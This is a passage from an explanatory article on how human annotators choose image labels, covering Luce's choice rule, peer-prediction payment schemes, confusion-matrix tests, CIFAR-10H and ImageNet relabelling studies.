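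Bracha and Chechik compared the scores with human choices by having three raters each type a label for 10,000 images from Open Images. They kept the images on which at least two raters agreed and, in their main test, ranked only labels that people had verified as correct. The top-scoring label matched the majority's choice in 64% of cases, close to the raters' agreement rate of 66%. Ranking by the classifier's confidence alone matched it in 49%. When they also allowed wrong labels and images whose majority label was outside the vocabulary, the match fell to 45%.

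They also tried a score based on how far a label narrows down which image in the collection the speaker means. This is closer to the game with three pictures, but it matched only 28% of the majority choices because it favored rare, very specific labels. People who label an image for no particular listener therefore don't seem to be trying to single it out from all others. The instructions also told raters to avoid overly generic terms, which weakens the 64% figure as evidence of a wish to inform. Informativeness can't explain a tick in the CONTAINS task either, because the annotator doesn't choose the word.

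### Getting paid for agreement

Requesters often include "gold" questions, whose answers they already know, and use the results to screen workers, weight their answers or set bonuses, as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes. If a match pays w and the annotator thinks the key has answer y with probability g(y), the utility of y is w × g(y). If the annotator trusts the key, the answer they think is most likely correct also has the highest utility. But Tsipras and colleagues took their control images from ImageNet's existing labels, so a worker who noticed a mistake in one of those labels would have been safer repeating it.

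When there is no answer key, a requester can compare workers' answers. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays a fixed amount C if two workers give the same answer and nothing otherwise. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that a worker's expected payment for an answer is C times the probability that the other worker also gives it.

Suppose the requester asks for the breed of the dalmatian with faint spots. The annotator is 90% sure it is a dalmatian, but knows that few people would recognize one without clear spots. They expect another worker to say "pointer" with probability 0.6 and "dalmatian" with probability 0.4. If a match pays $1, answering "pointer" earns 60 cents on average and answering "dalmatian" earns 40. If we measure utility in dollars and set β = 5, the annotator answers "pointer" 73% of the time. If their goal were to be correct, they would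 answer "dalmatian" 98% of the time with the same β. Output agreement rewards honesty only if workers think their own answer is also the most likely answer from others.

Peer prediction schemes are payment schemes designed to fix this. In the original version, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) traces to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues, the requester treats each answer as a forecast of what another worker will say. Answering "dalmatian" might count as forecasting a 0.4 probability that the other worker will say "dalmatian", and answering "pointer" as forecasting a 0.07 probability of the same thing. The requester then scores the forecast, for example by the log of the probability it gave to the other worker's actual answer. The annotator expects a score of −0.67 from answering "dalmatian" and −1.11 from answering "pointer", so the honest answer has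 the higher expected score even though "pointer" is the more common answer. The scheme is difficult to use because the requester has to know how much each observation changes workers' expectations.

Faltings and colleagues avoid this with a scheme called the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an answer that has been rare. The simplest version pays 1/R(y) for a match on y, where R(y) is the share of earlier answers that were y. If 90% of earlier answers were "pointer" and 10% were "dalmatian", a match pays 1.11 on "pointer" and 10 on "dalmatian". The annotator expects 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67 from answering "pointer" and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from answering "dalmatian". A worker who ignores the photograph and knows only the earlier shares expects 1 from either answer. Honesty pays best only if workers expect others to be honest, start from roughly the published shares, and, on seeing a dalmatian,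 raise their estimate for "dalmatian" by a larger factor than for any other answer.

Workers can exploit these schemes by coordinating. If everyone always says "dalmatian", every pair matches and earns 10, at least until the requester updates the shares. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof for the case where two workers answer a single question with two possible answers. The proof shows that any scheme that asks only for their answers and makes honesty stable also has a stable pattern of uninformative answers that pays more.

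*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a remedy that uses many questions. It pays each of two workers their average agreement on the same question minus their average agreement across different questions. Workers who always say "pointer" get 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose honest workers say "dalmatian" for 30% of photographs and "pointer" for the rest, and agree on 90% of all photographs. Across different photographs they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3² + 0.7²), so each earns 0.90 − 0.58 = 0.32.

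This works only if the workers can't find something easier to agree on. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that peer prediction fails when workers can coordinate on signals about an item that take little effort to observe. For example, the workers above might ignore the dog and say "dalmatian" whenever the photograph was taken indoors. If half the photographs were taken indoors, the workers would always agree on the same photograph and agree half the time on different ones, earning 0.5 instead of 0.32. Gao and colleagues recommend checking a random share of answers against a trusted evaluator's and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They found that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer trusted answers.

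*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and proves that honesty is approximately optimal with enough participants, even if their prior beliefs differ. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes a new payment scheme for crowdsourced data but warns that paying for effort may disadvantage workers who have little time or don't know the task well. A payment scheme is part of the annotator's utility, so a "Pointer" label from a worker paid for agreement may only be a guess at the other workers' labels.

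### Giving a personal judgement

Some questions ask about the annotator as much as the item. If the requester asks whether the dalmatian looks frightening, someone whom a dog once bit may honestly say yes while most people say no. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe what annotator i takes to be the truth about an item as a shared interpretation, m, plus a personal deviation, d_i. Treating these as numbers and using their sum as the utility of "yes", with "no" at zero, gives

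P_i(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + d_i)))

With β = 1 and m = −1, an annotator says yes with probability 0.27 if their personal deviation d_i is 0, and 0.88 if it is 3.

One view of such disagreement sets every d_i to zero. Each item then has one right answer, which annotators miss because the item is hard, they have a general bias, or they slip. The Dawid–Skene model and most of the methods in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* work this way. If three of nine annotators call a comment offensive, such a method will usually label it not offensive and treat the three votes as errors. On the other view, which researchers call human label variation, the same votes may show that a third of people find the comment offensive, which a majority label would hide.

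Annotators can still make mistakes under the second view. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two annotators who label each comment twice. For "You're being ridiculous", one answers "offensive" and the other "not offensive" both times, and each stands by their answer on review. For "Whatever you say, boss", both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing the sarcasm, so that annotator's answer is wrong by their own standard.

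Chew and colleagues tested which view fits real data by analyzing 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). Nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items) when they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves. The odds of an answer departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, but annotators were less likely to reject their own answers on them.

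Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better, but the evidence is mixed. By their own test, individual truths should make the variance between answerers, and between answerer-reviewer pairs, much larger than the variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 for answerers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The variance between reviewers was higher (1.16), but some reviewers may just have been more lenient. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two annotators may keep agreeing because they share a shortcut or the same training, and four annotators are too few to rule this out.

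Even if both sides of a disagreement are valid, people building a dataset with one label per item must choose between the annotators' answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a group decision. They argue that the people a system affects, who are usually not its annotators, should also have a say in which labels it uses and whose answers count.

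## How well Luce's rule fits human classifications

An annotator's goals and beliefs are hard to observe, and the psychologists who first fitted Luce's rule to classifications did so without using them. In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears one stimulus at a time, such as a letter or a tone, and chooses its name from a fixed list of responses. Many trials produce a confusion matrix for that person. In 1963 Luce published a version of his rule for these matrices, in which the strength of a response is a similarity multiplied by a bias.

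### Similarity and bias

Let s_ij be how similar stimulus i is to stimulus j for the person judging, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b_j be their bias toward response j. (This b is not the belief b(y) of the earlier formulas.) The probability of response j to stimulus i is

P(j | i) = b_j s_ij / (sum of b_k s_ik over all responses k)

Every stimulus has a similarity of 1 to itself, and similarity is symmetric (s_ij = s_ji). Only the ratios between biases matter, so they can be scaled to sum to 1. Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, calls the similarities sensory parameters and the biases motivational ones. The similarities describe which stimuli a person mixes up. The bias b_j is the probability of response j when the person has no idea which stimulus appeared. The model assumes that similarities and biases are independent,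 so a reward for one response should change the biases but not the similarities.

Suppose an annotator labels dogs of three breeds. The similarity is 0.4 between Scotch terriers and toy terriers, 0.2 between Scotch terriers and Lhasa apsos, and 0.1 between toy terriers and Lhasa apsos. The annotator's biases are 0.6 for "Scotch terrier" and 0.2 for each of the other names. For a toy terrier, the strengths are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for "Scotch terrier", 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for "toy terrier" and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for "Lhasa apso". Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the middle row of the table.

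| True breed | "Scotch terrier" | "toy terrier" | "Lhasa apso" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotch terrier | 0.833 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| toy terrier | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.043 |
| Lhasa apso | 0.353 | 0.059 | 0.588 |

This annotator calls a toy terrier "Scotch terrier" 52% of the time but calls a Scotch terrier "toy terrier" only 11% of the time, even though the similarity is the same in both directions. With equal biases, the annotator would name toy terriers correctly 67% of the time instead of 43%, without being any better at telling the breeds apart.

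An experimenter can recover both the similarities and the biases from the table alone. For two classes, dividing the product of the two error probabilities by the product of the two probabilities of a correct answer cancels the biases, and the square root of the result is the similarity. For the two terriers, (0.111 × 0.522) / (0.833 × 0.435) = 0.16, so their similarity is 0.4.

Neither parameter is a preference. Similarity describes perception, and bias can have several causes. An annotator could overuse "Scotch terrier" because the name is more familiar, because they expect more Scotch terriers in the batch, because the name comes first on the list, or because it pays better. Only the last involves something the annotator wants. Setting β u(j, i) = log b_j + log s_ij turns the model into a softmax choice, but this works for any biases and similarities, so the "utility" only restates how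 often the annotator gave each answer. The table could also describe someone who gives each answer as often as they believe it to be correct, with b_j as the prior probability of breed j and s_ij proportional to the chance that a dog of that breed would look like this one.

### What a confusion matrix can test

A single confusion matrix cannot contradict Luce's rule. If an annotator gives three answers to a picture with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, strengths of 5, 3 and 2 reproduce them exactly. The 1963 model makes testable predictions only because it assumes that similarity is symmetric. With n classes, the matrix has n(n − 1) free entries, since each row adds up to one. The model has n(n − 1)/2 similarities and n − 1 free biases, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 testable predictions. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, as in the matrix James Townsend published in 1971, there are 650 free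 entries and 350 parameters, which leaves 300 predictions.

With three classes, Luce's rule makes one prediction, that two products are equal. One is the product of the probabilities of calling a Scotch terrier a toy terrier, a toy terrier a Lhasa apso, and a Lhasa apso a Scotch terrier. The other is the product of the probabilities of the three reverse mistakes. They must be equal because each contains every similarity and every bias exactly once, and in the table above both come to 0.0017. This property, called quasi-symmetry, allows one-sided confusions only if a general tendency to overuse some names can explain them. If people often made the first three mistakes and rarely the reverse three, no set of biases could account for it, because people would be overusing each name for one breed and underusing it for another.

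De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce’s Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published confusion matrices. He found systematic violations of quasi-symmetry and concluded that the model does not apply universally. Dropping the symmetry assumption but keeping Luce's rule would give the model at least as many parameters as the matrix has free entries, so it could fit any confusion matrix.

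Combining answers from people who each satisfy quasi-symmetry can also produce a matrix that violates it. Suppose a second annotator has the same similarities as the first but favors "Lhasa apso", with biases of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Averaging the two annotators' tables gives products of 0.0035 in one direction and 0.0030 in the other, so the pooled answers don't fit the model even though each annotator follows it exactly. Most labelling data pool many people, so such violations are likely even if the model is right about each person.

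### Two listeners and eight tones

Kornbrot avoided the pooling problem by analyzing each person separately. Two undergraduates heard tones at eight levels of loudness and identified each with a digit from 1 to 8. They did this in a neutral condition and in one where payoffs gave them a reason to favor some responses.

Kornbrot compared Luce's model with one based on Thurstone's work. In Thurstone's model, a tone produces a noisy impression somewhere on an internal scale of loudness. The listener has divided the scale into eight intervals and names the one the impression falls in. Deriving Luce's rule from Gumbel errors requires a separate impression of each option, but a listener judging loudness has only one. Kornbrot showed that in this case the two models make conflicting predictions when there are three or more categories.

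With eight tones, Luce's model needs 28 similarities, while Thurstone's needs seven numbers to space the tones along the scale. To make the comparison fair, Kornbrot assumed, as Luce had suggested, that the similarity of two tones is the product of the similarities between neighboring tones from one to the other. Seven similarities then determine the rest. She found no significant departures from Thurstone's model but large ones from Luce's, especially when payoffs favored some responses.

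Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, argued that the product assumption had caused the failure. He drew on the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1957 proposal to represent stimuli as points in a psychological space, with similarity falling as distance grows. If the tones lie on a line, the product assumption amounts to setting similarity equal to exp(−d), where d is the distance between two tones. Nosofsky instead used the Gaussian function exp(−d²), which stays high over short distances and then falls much faster. He changed nothing else, and both versions have the same number of parameters.

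The table gives each model's chi-square value, which measures the gap between the model's predictions and the actual counts. A correct model should have a value close to its degrees of freedom, which ranged from 20 to 30 in these tests. The Thurstone column shows the better of two versions Kornbrot fitted.

| Listener and condition | Thurstone | Luce, similarity exp(−d) | Luce, similarity exp(−d²) |
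|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1, neutral | 36.7 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| Listener 2, neutral | 29.1 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Listener 1, payoffs | 32.1 | 289.0 | 21.9 |
| Listener 2, payoffs | 13.1 | 245.5 | 19.6 |

Luce's model with Gaussian similarity fits slightly better than Thurstone's in three of the four cases and slightly worse in the fourth. Only the exponential version departs significantly from the data.

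A calculation suggests why the exponential version did so badly with payoffs. Suppose neighboring tones have a similarity of 0.5, and the listener's bias doubles with each step toward the quiet end. Under the product assumption, similarity halves with each step while bias doubles, so the two cancel. The listener would be as likely to confuse a loud tone with one three steps quieter as to name it correctly. With Gaussian similarity, the similarity three steps away is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. Multiplying this by a bias of 8 gives the quieter tone a strength of only 0.016 relative to the correct answer. Strong biases therefore magnify errors in the assumed similarities of distant tones that would hardly matter if the biases were equal.

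Nosofsky's fitted parameters also allow a rough check on whether payoffs affect only the biases. In the neutral condition, each listener's bias toward the quietest response was within 10% of their bias toward the loudest. In the payoff condition, the bias toward the quietest was 53 times the bias toward the loudest for one listener and 99 times for the other. But the fitted distance between the quietest and loudest tones also grew, by 25% for the first listener and 18% for the second, although the model assumes that payoffs don't change it. The listeners may have had more practice or been more attentive in one condition, or the model may not separate perception from bias as cleanly as it is meant to.

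The reanalysis left another problem unsolved. When Kornbrot tested the model's predictions one at a time, the main failures seemed to involve the bias assumptions, which amount to quasi-symmetry. Gaussian similarity is also symmetric, so switching to it should not have repaired those failures. Nosofsky called this a puzzle for future work. Kornbrot had warned that overall chi-square tests are better than tests of single predictions at detecting failures but worse at locating their cause.

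The best-fitting similarity function seems to depend on experience. In the datasets that Nosofsky examined, the exponential function did better when people were still learning which response went with which stimulus, and the Gaussian did better when they were well practised. Shepard had predicted that the function would depend on feedback, with a Gaussian when feedback is rare. But the listeners in Kornbrot's experiment received feedback on every trial, and the Gaussian still fitted their responses. Annotators often start without practice and rarely learn whether they were right, so neither group of experiments matches their situation very well.

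Kornbrot told Nosofsky she was intrigued that two such different models could fit a fairly rich dataset equally well. This should caution anyone interpreting labels, because the models disagree about what happens in the person's head. The uncertainty also extends beyond judgments of loudness. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce’s choice rule and signal detection theory* compares softmax with the theory that people act on noisy internal signals, and suggests that researchers choose between the two more by their field's tradition than by evidence.

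### Ten thousand small photographs

Photographs differ in many ways, unlike tones that differ only in one respect the experimenter controls, so applying Luce's rule to photographs requires a way to measure the distances between them. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, took those distances from neural networks and used them to predict human answers.

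They first collected the answers in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. The images come from the test set of CIFAR-10, a computer vision dataset of color pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels. The test set has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the pictures one at a time, enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, with the ten class names arranged in a circle around each one. They had to click one name as quickly and accurately as possible. The order of the names differed between workers, so a habit of clicking in one place would not favor the same class in everyone's answers.

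Each worker practised on 60 other pictures, in three blocks of 20, and had to repeat any block in which they scored below 75%. They then classified 200 pictures, 20 from each class, with an obvious picture after every 20 as an attention check. The task took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50. Battleday and colleagues removed the answers of the 14 workers, out of 2,571, who scored below 75% on the attention checks, which left 511,400 classifications.

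Each CIFAR-10H picture has 47 to 63 answers, with an average of 51. If half of all workers would call a picture a cat, the share observed among 51 of them has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the nine annotators that Tsipras and colleagues used. Workers chose the official class 95% of the time on average, but individual workers ranged from 71% to 100%, and individual pictures from 9% to 100%. Workers also chose among visible alternatives, so CIFAR-10H is closer to the CLASSIFY task than to the yes-or-no question behind ImageNet's labels.

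Battleday and colleagues calculated the probability that a worker assigns picture x to class i with what they call the Luce–Shepard rule:

P(i | x) = S_i(x)^γ / (sum of S_k(x)^γ over the ten classes)

Here S_i(x) is the similarity of the picture to class i, and γ is a response-scaling parameter that works like β. There is no separate bias for each class.

The models differ in how they calculate similarity to a class. A prototype model compares the picture with a single summary of the class, such as the average of its members, and sets S_i = exp(−d_i), where d_i is the squared distance between them. The rule then becomes a softmax with utility −d_i and β = γ. Suppose a blurred picture has squared distances of 1 from the average cat, 2 from the average dog and 4 from the average frog, and is far from the average of every other class. At γ = 1, people would call it a cat with probability 0.71,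 a dog with probability 0.26 and a frog with probability 0.04. At γ = 3, they would call it a cat with probability 0.95.

An exemplar model assumes that people remember individual members of each class, compare the picture with all of them, and add up the similarities. One close match can then raise the total a lot, even if the picture is unlike the average member. Laboratory studies with simple artificial stimuli had mostly favored exemplar models, because people can learn irregular boundaries between classes that a comparison with averages cannot reproduce.

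Battleday and colleagues tested four prototype models and two exemplar models. The classic prototype model uses the average of each class and has γ as its only free parameter. Two others adjust how much each feature of a picture counts, either in the same way for all classes or separately for each one. The fourth, the hyperplane model, learns the boundary between every pair of classes from people's answers. One exemplar model treats all features equally, and the other learns how much weight to give each feature.

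They ran these models on four numerical descriptions of the pictures. Two came from AlexNet and DenseNet, neural networks trained on labeled examples to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, with accuracies of 82% and 93%. The third came from BiGAN, a network trained without labels, and the fourth from an older method that records the directions of edges in a picture. As a baseline, they also tested how well AlexNet's and DenseNet's own class probabilities predicted people's answers.

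Fit depended most on the description. Battleday and colleagues measured fit by the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that a model assigns to all the answers people gave. It is negative, and values closer to zero are better. With descriptions from AlexNet or DenseNet, it was roughly half as far from zero as with the other two, and DenseNet's descriptions gave the best fits. Prototype models did best on every description. On those from AlexNet and DenseNet, the three flexible prototype models also beat the baseline, which was the networks' own probabilities. The exemplar model with attention roughly equaled the baseline, and the classic prototype model fell below it. When Battleday and colleagues added a penalty for extra parameters, the hyperplane model, which has parameters for all 45 pairs of classes, dropped to the level of the baseline.

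Every prototype and exemplar model in these comparisons used Luce's rule, so the comparisons test different ways of calculating strength and provide little evidence about the rule itself. The flexible models also had an advantage in the final comparison. Battleday and colleagues chose the models' settings by cross-validation, in which a model learns from some pictures and predicts answers to others. They then averaged the parameters from the different rounds and scored the models on all 10,000 pictures, so each final model had already learned from the pictures it was scored on. The penalty for extra parameters only partly corrects for this. AlexNet and DenseNet had also learned from CIFAR-10's labels, so their descriptions separated the ten classes before the psychological models were applied.

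Battleday and colleagues estimated γ but did not report its value. The value would be hard to compare with other estimates anyway, because γ, like β, depends on the units of utility, which are squared distances in the classic prototype model. In the models that learn how much each feature counts, γ has no separate meaning because changing the feature weights can offset any change in γ, so a large γ would not show that workers were especially rational.

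CIFAR-10H also cannot be used to test whether people's answers satisfy IIA, because every worker saw all ten names. Testing IIA requires an experiment that restricts the available responses, as Shipley and Luce's 1964 experiment did.

### From pooled answers to individual choices

Like ImageNet's selection frequencies, the shares in CIFAR-10H combine answers from different people. If 70% of workers call a blurred picture a cat and the rest call it a dog, Luce's rule fits these shares exactly, even if every worker is certain and answers without noise. A single γ also hides differences in how consistent people are, which may be large, since some workers chose the official class in 71% of cases and others in all of them.

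Even if each worker did answer randomly in the proportions Luce's rule predicts, they need not be maximizing anything. Suppose a worker looks at the blurred picture, one remembered animal comes to mind with a probability proportional to its similarity to the picture, and the worker clicks its name. The chance of clicking "cat" is then the summed similarity of all remembered cats divided by the summed similarity of all remembered animals, which is exactly the exemplar model with γ = 1. The worker follows Luce's rule because of how their memory works, without ever comparing the values of different answers.

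Changing the rewards is a better test of whether people choose answers for what those answers achieve. If "dog" started to pay twice as much, a worker trying to earn more would say "dog" more often, while one who clicks whatever comes to mind would not change. Kornbrot's two listeners did change their answers in the expected direction when the payoffs changed. This is better evidence of a goal than a close fit in the neutral condition, but it comes from only two people and doesn't show that they earned as much as they could have. CIFAR-10H offers no such evidence because its workers all earned the same $1.50.

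## How the options shown change the meaning of a label

Every worker who labeled CIFAR-10H saw the same ten names and clicked one of them. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures saw one class at a time and could only select a picture or leave it, so an ImageNet label doesn't record a choice among all 1,000 class names.

### Confirming a class and choosing one

Let u(y, x) be the utility of saying that picture x shows class y, and let u₀ be the utility of leaving the picture unselected. A worker in the CONTAINS task has only these two options, so a Boltzmann-rational worker confirms the class with probability

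P(select x as y) = exp(β u(y, x)) / (exp(β u(y, x)) + exp(β u₀))

Under the usual softmax formula, an annotator who has to pick one class from a list S picks y with probability exp(β u(y, x)) divided by the sum of exp(β u(z, x)) over every class z in S.

If every class gained the same amount of utility, workers would confirm classes more often, but their choices from a list would stay the same.

Suppose a photograph shows a small terrier and part of a soccer ball, and the worker can't tell whether the dog is a Norfolk terrier or a Norwich terrier. Both terrier names have a utility of 2, while "soccer ball" and leaving the picture unselected each have a utility of 0. At β = 1, if "Norfolk terrier" is the only class on the page, the worker confirms it with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.88. If the worker instead chooses one of the three classes, the probability of picking "Norfolk terrier"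 falls to 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.47.

| Class | Confirmed when shown alone | Chosen from the three |
|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Norwich terrier | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| soccer ball | 0.50 | 0.06 |

If a search for Norfolk terriers found this photograph and workers confirmed that it showed one, ImageNet lists it as a Norfolk terrier. Someone who reads that label as a choice among the three classes will conclude that the workers preferred "Norfolk" to "Norwich", even though nobody compared the two.

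The mistake gets worse with more votes. A dataset user might compare two accounts of the workers. In the first, both terrier names have a utility of 2, as above. In the second, the workers are sure that the dog isn't a Norwich terrier, and that name has a utility of 0. Under the formula for choosing, "Norfolk terrier" has a probability of 0.47 in the first account and 0.79 in the second, so each vote for that name favors the second account by 1.7 to 1, and ten votes favor it by 180 to 1. Under the formula for confirming, the probability is 0.88 in both accounts, so these votes can't favor either account, however many there are.

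Since workers would confirm either breed equally often, the recorded label depends only on which search returned the photograph. If the Norfolk query was three times as likely to return it as the other breed's query, the odds that its label is "Norfolk terrier" are three to one.

Votes on several classes for the same photograph could reveal workers' preferences among those classes. If IIA holds, the odds of choosing "Norfolk terrier" over "soccer ball" equal the odds of confirming the first (7.39 to 1) divided by the odds of confirming the second (1 to 1). This works only if leaving a picture unselected is worth the same to workers in every grid. It also requires votes on more than the proposed class, which Tsipras and colleagues collected.

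### Showing the labels together

Tsipras and colleagues needed 3,934 grids to ask workers about all the potential labels for their 10,000 images in the CONTAINS format. They then made a shortlist of labels for each image. They always kept the ImageNet label, however few workers had selected it, and added any label that at least half of the workers had selected. They also added any label that had at least one vote and was more than five steps from the ImageNet label in the WordNet hierarchy, because a distant class probably names a different object. If the shortlist still had fewer than five labels, they added the next most selected ones, and they usually cut long shortlists to six.

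The CLASSIFY task used 6,761 images for which at least one other label had at least half the selection frequency of the ImageNet label. The team also left out 150 images that no worker had selected for their ImageNet label, since those labels were probably mistakes. They discarded about 2% of the CLASSIFY answers because the annotator had marked nothing or had named a main label without marking it as valid.

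In the CONTAINS votes, confirming one label often did not rule out others. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as the ImageNet label, and for more than 70%, they selected another label at least half as often. Some of these other labels were correct because the image showed two objects. But annotators found more than one object in only 2,156 images, about 22%, so at least roughly 18% of all images showed a single object and still had another label that workers selected as often as the ImageNet label or more. For some single-object images, workers selected as many as ten classes.

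Annotators chose fewer labels in the CLASSIFY task, where Tsipras and colleagues counted a label for the main object if at least two annotators picked it. They take this drop as a sign that the CONTAINS format itself causes much of the confusion. The two formulas support this, and they predict a drop even if annotators neither look more carefully nor learn anything from the list. Suppose the dog is probably a Norfolk terrier, so that label has utility 2, while "Border terrier" has utility 0, the same as leaving the picture unselected. When "Border terrier" is shown alone, half of the annotators tick it, so at least two of nine tick it in 98% of cases. When it is shown beside "Norfolk terrier", only 12% choose it, and at least two of nine do so in only 29% of cases.

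Two equally good labels would not produce this drop. If annotators divided their choices between Norfolk and Norwich terriers as in the first table, each name would get at least two of nine choices in 97% of cases. The drop therefore suggests that many labels workers had confirmed were noticeably worse than the best one, and that workers ticked them because the page showed nothing better.

Seeing other classes can also change what annotators believe. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture labeled "quill" and another labeled "passenger car". Both labels seem plausible until you learn that ImageNet also has classes for feather boas and school buses. The longer list adds terms to the denominator of the formula, but it also lowers the utility of "quill", because the annotator now has a better explanation for the feathers. Luce's rule with fixed utilities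 doesn't allow for this change in utility, so predicting choices from a list using votes on classes shown alone may give wrong results.

Beyer and colleagues designed a third format to address this problem. Six classifiers proposed labels for each of the 50,000 validation images, and when they all agreed with ImageNet, the team kept the label. For the other 24,889 images, five annotators saw up to eight candidate labels at once and judged each one separately. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the label was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. If an image had more than eight candidates, the team divided them between tasks according to the WordNet hierarchy.

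This format shows annotators alternative classes without making them choose between them. An annotator can answer "yes" to both a dog and a ball, or "maybe" to two breeds of terrier. The 95% rule also sets how sure every annotator should be before answering "yes", whereas ImageNet's workers each had to decide that for themselves. A "yes" in this format shows that the annotator accepted the class with some of the alternatives in view, but it still isn't a preference for one class over another.

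The options shown also affect the labels a model gives. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that take both images and text had 10–15% lower accuracy on multiple-choice tests when the wrong answers were easy to confuse with the right one than when they were random.

### Pictures with more than one object

When a picture shows a terrier and a soccer ball, "terrier" and "soccer ball" are both correct labels. An annotator who names the main object has to judge which one is more prominent, so the utility of an answer depends on the object's prominence as well as on whether the answer is true.

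Tsipras and colleagues identified 2,156 pictures with more than one object, based on a majority vote of annotators. In 650 of these (30%), most annotators named a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. For example, pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whom annotators label "military uniform". The workers who confirmed "pickelhaube" were right, since the helmet is there and the instructions told them to ignore other objects. It would be a mistake to read their answer as a judgement that the helmet stands out more than the uniform.

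For some classes, ImageNet's single label is close to arbitrary. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the pictures labeled "desktop computer" and a keyboard in 78%. Picking one of the correct labels at random for each of these pictures would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time.

Estimates of how many ImageNet pictures need more than one label vary a lot with the labelling procedure. The highest comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set. Each annotator worked through a group of related classes and studied the pictures and definitions before labelling. They saw a model's 20 most likely classes beside each picture, with examples of each class. The table uses the percentages Volkov and colleagues collected.

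| Relabelling | What annotators saw | Pictures with more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | up to eight labels, each judged yes, no or maybe | 14.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | a shortlist, with one label allowed per object | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | a group of related classes and 20 suggestions | 33.3% |

The number of options shown can't explain all of these differences. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their original instructions, which told annotators to label every object they could find. They later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately, because the number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Tsipras and colleagues used only a fifth of the images, and the three teams also treated near-synonymous classes differently.

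### Classes that annotators do not think of

Even a complete list doesn't guarantee that annotators consider every class on it. Russakovsky and colleagues measured how well people do at ImageNet's full task. Their interface showed one picture beside all 1,000 class names, with 13 example pictures for each class and related classes next to each other. Annotators could scroll or search, and could give up to five answers. They found that untrained people most often went wrong because they didn't know the right class existed.

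They therefore relied on two people who had practiced. One trained on 500 images, labeled 1,500 more, and missed the correct class in 5.1% of those. About a quarter of the errors (18) happened because the annotator was unaware of the class, and the label usually seemed obvious once someone pointed it out. The other trained on only 100 images and missed the correct class in 12% of 258 images. In almost half of those errors, the annotator had not noticed that the right class was an option.

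In these errors, the annotator never considered the missing class, which could have had the highest utility of all. If S contains all 1,000 classes, the softmax formula wrongly treats that class as one the annotator considered and thought worse than the five they gave.

Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers, who may not notice every product on a shelf. Economists usually infer that a person prefers what they chose to the other available options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) argues that this inference fails when the researcher does not observe that person's options.

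### When the learner assumes the wrong options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies how much harm results when a robot that learns from people's choices is wrong about which options they considered. In its opening example, a store sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

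Freedman and colleagues divide such mistakes into five classes, A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3. The letter is A if the person had the best option for their true goal, and B if the robot wrongly assumes they did. The number is 1 if the robot leaves out options the person had, 2 if it adds options they didn't have, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1 because a robot that only leaves options out can't have wrongly added the best one. The researchers set aside cases where the person chooses an option the robot assumed they didn't have, since that choice would reveal that the robot's assumptions were wrong.

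The table matches each class to a labelling case, with the dataset user in the role of the robot. These cases are not from the paper, but the last column gives the average harm in the paper's experiments.

| Class | Labelling case | Mean regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | An annotator rightly picks "Norfolk terrier" from all 24 terrier breeds in ImageNet. The user assumes a choice between two. | 0.04 |
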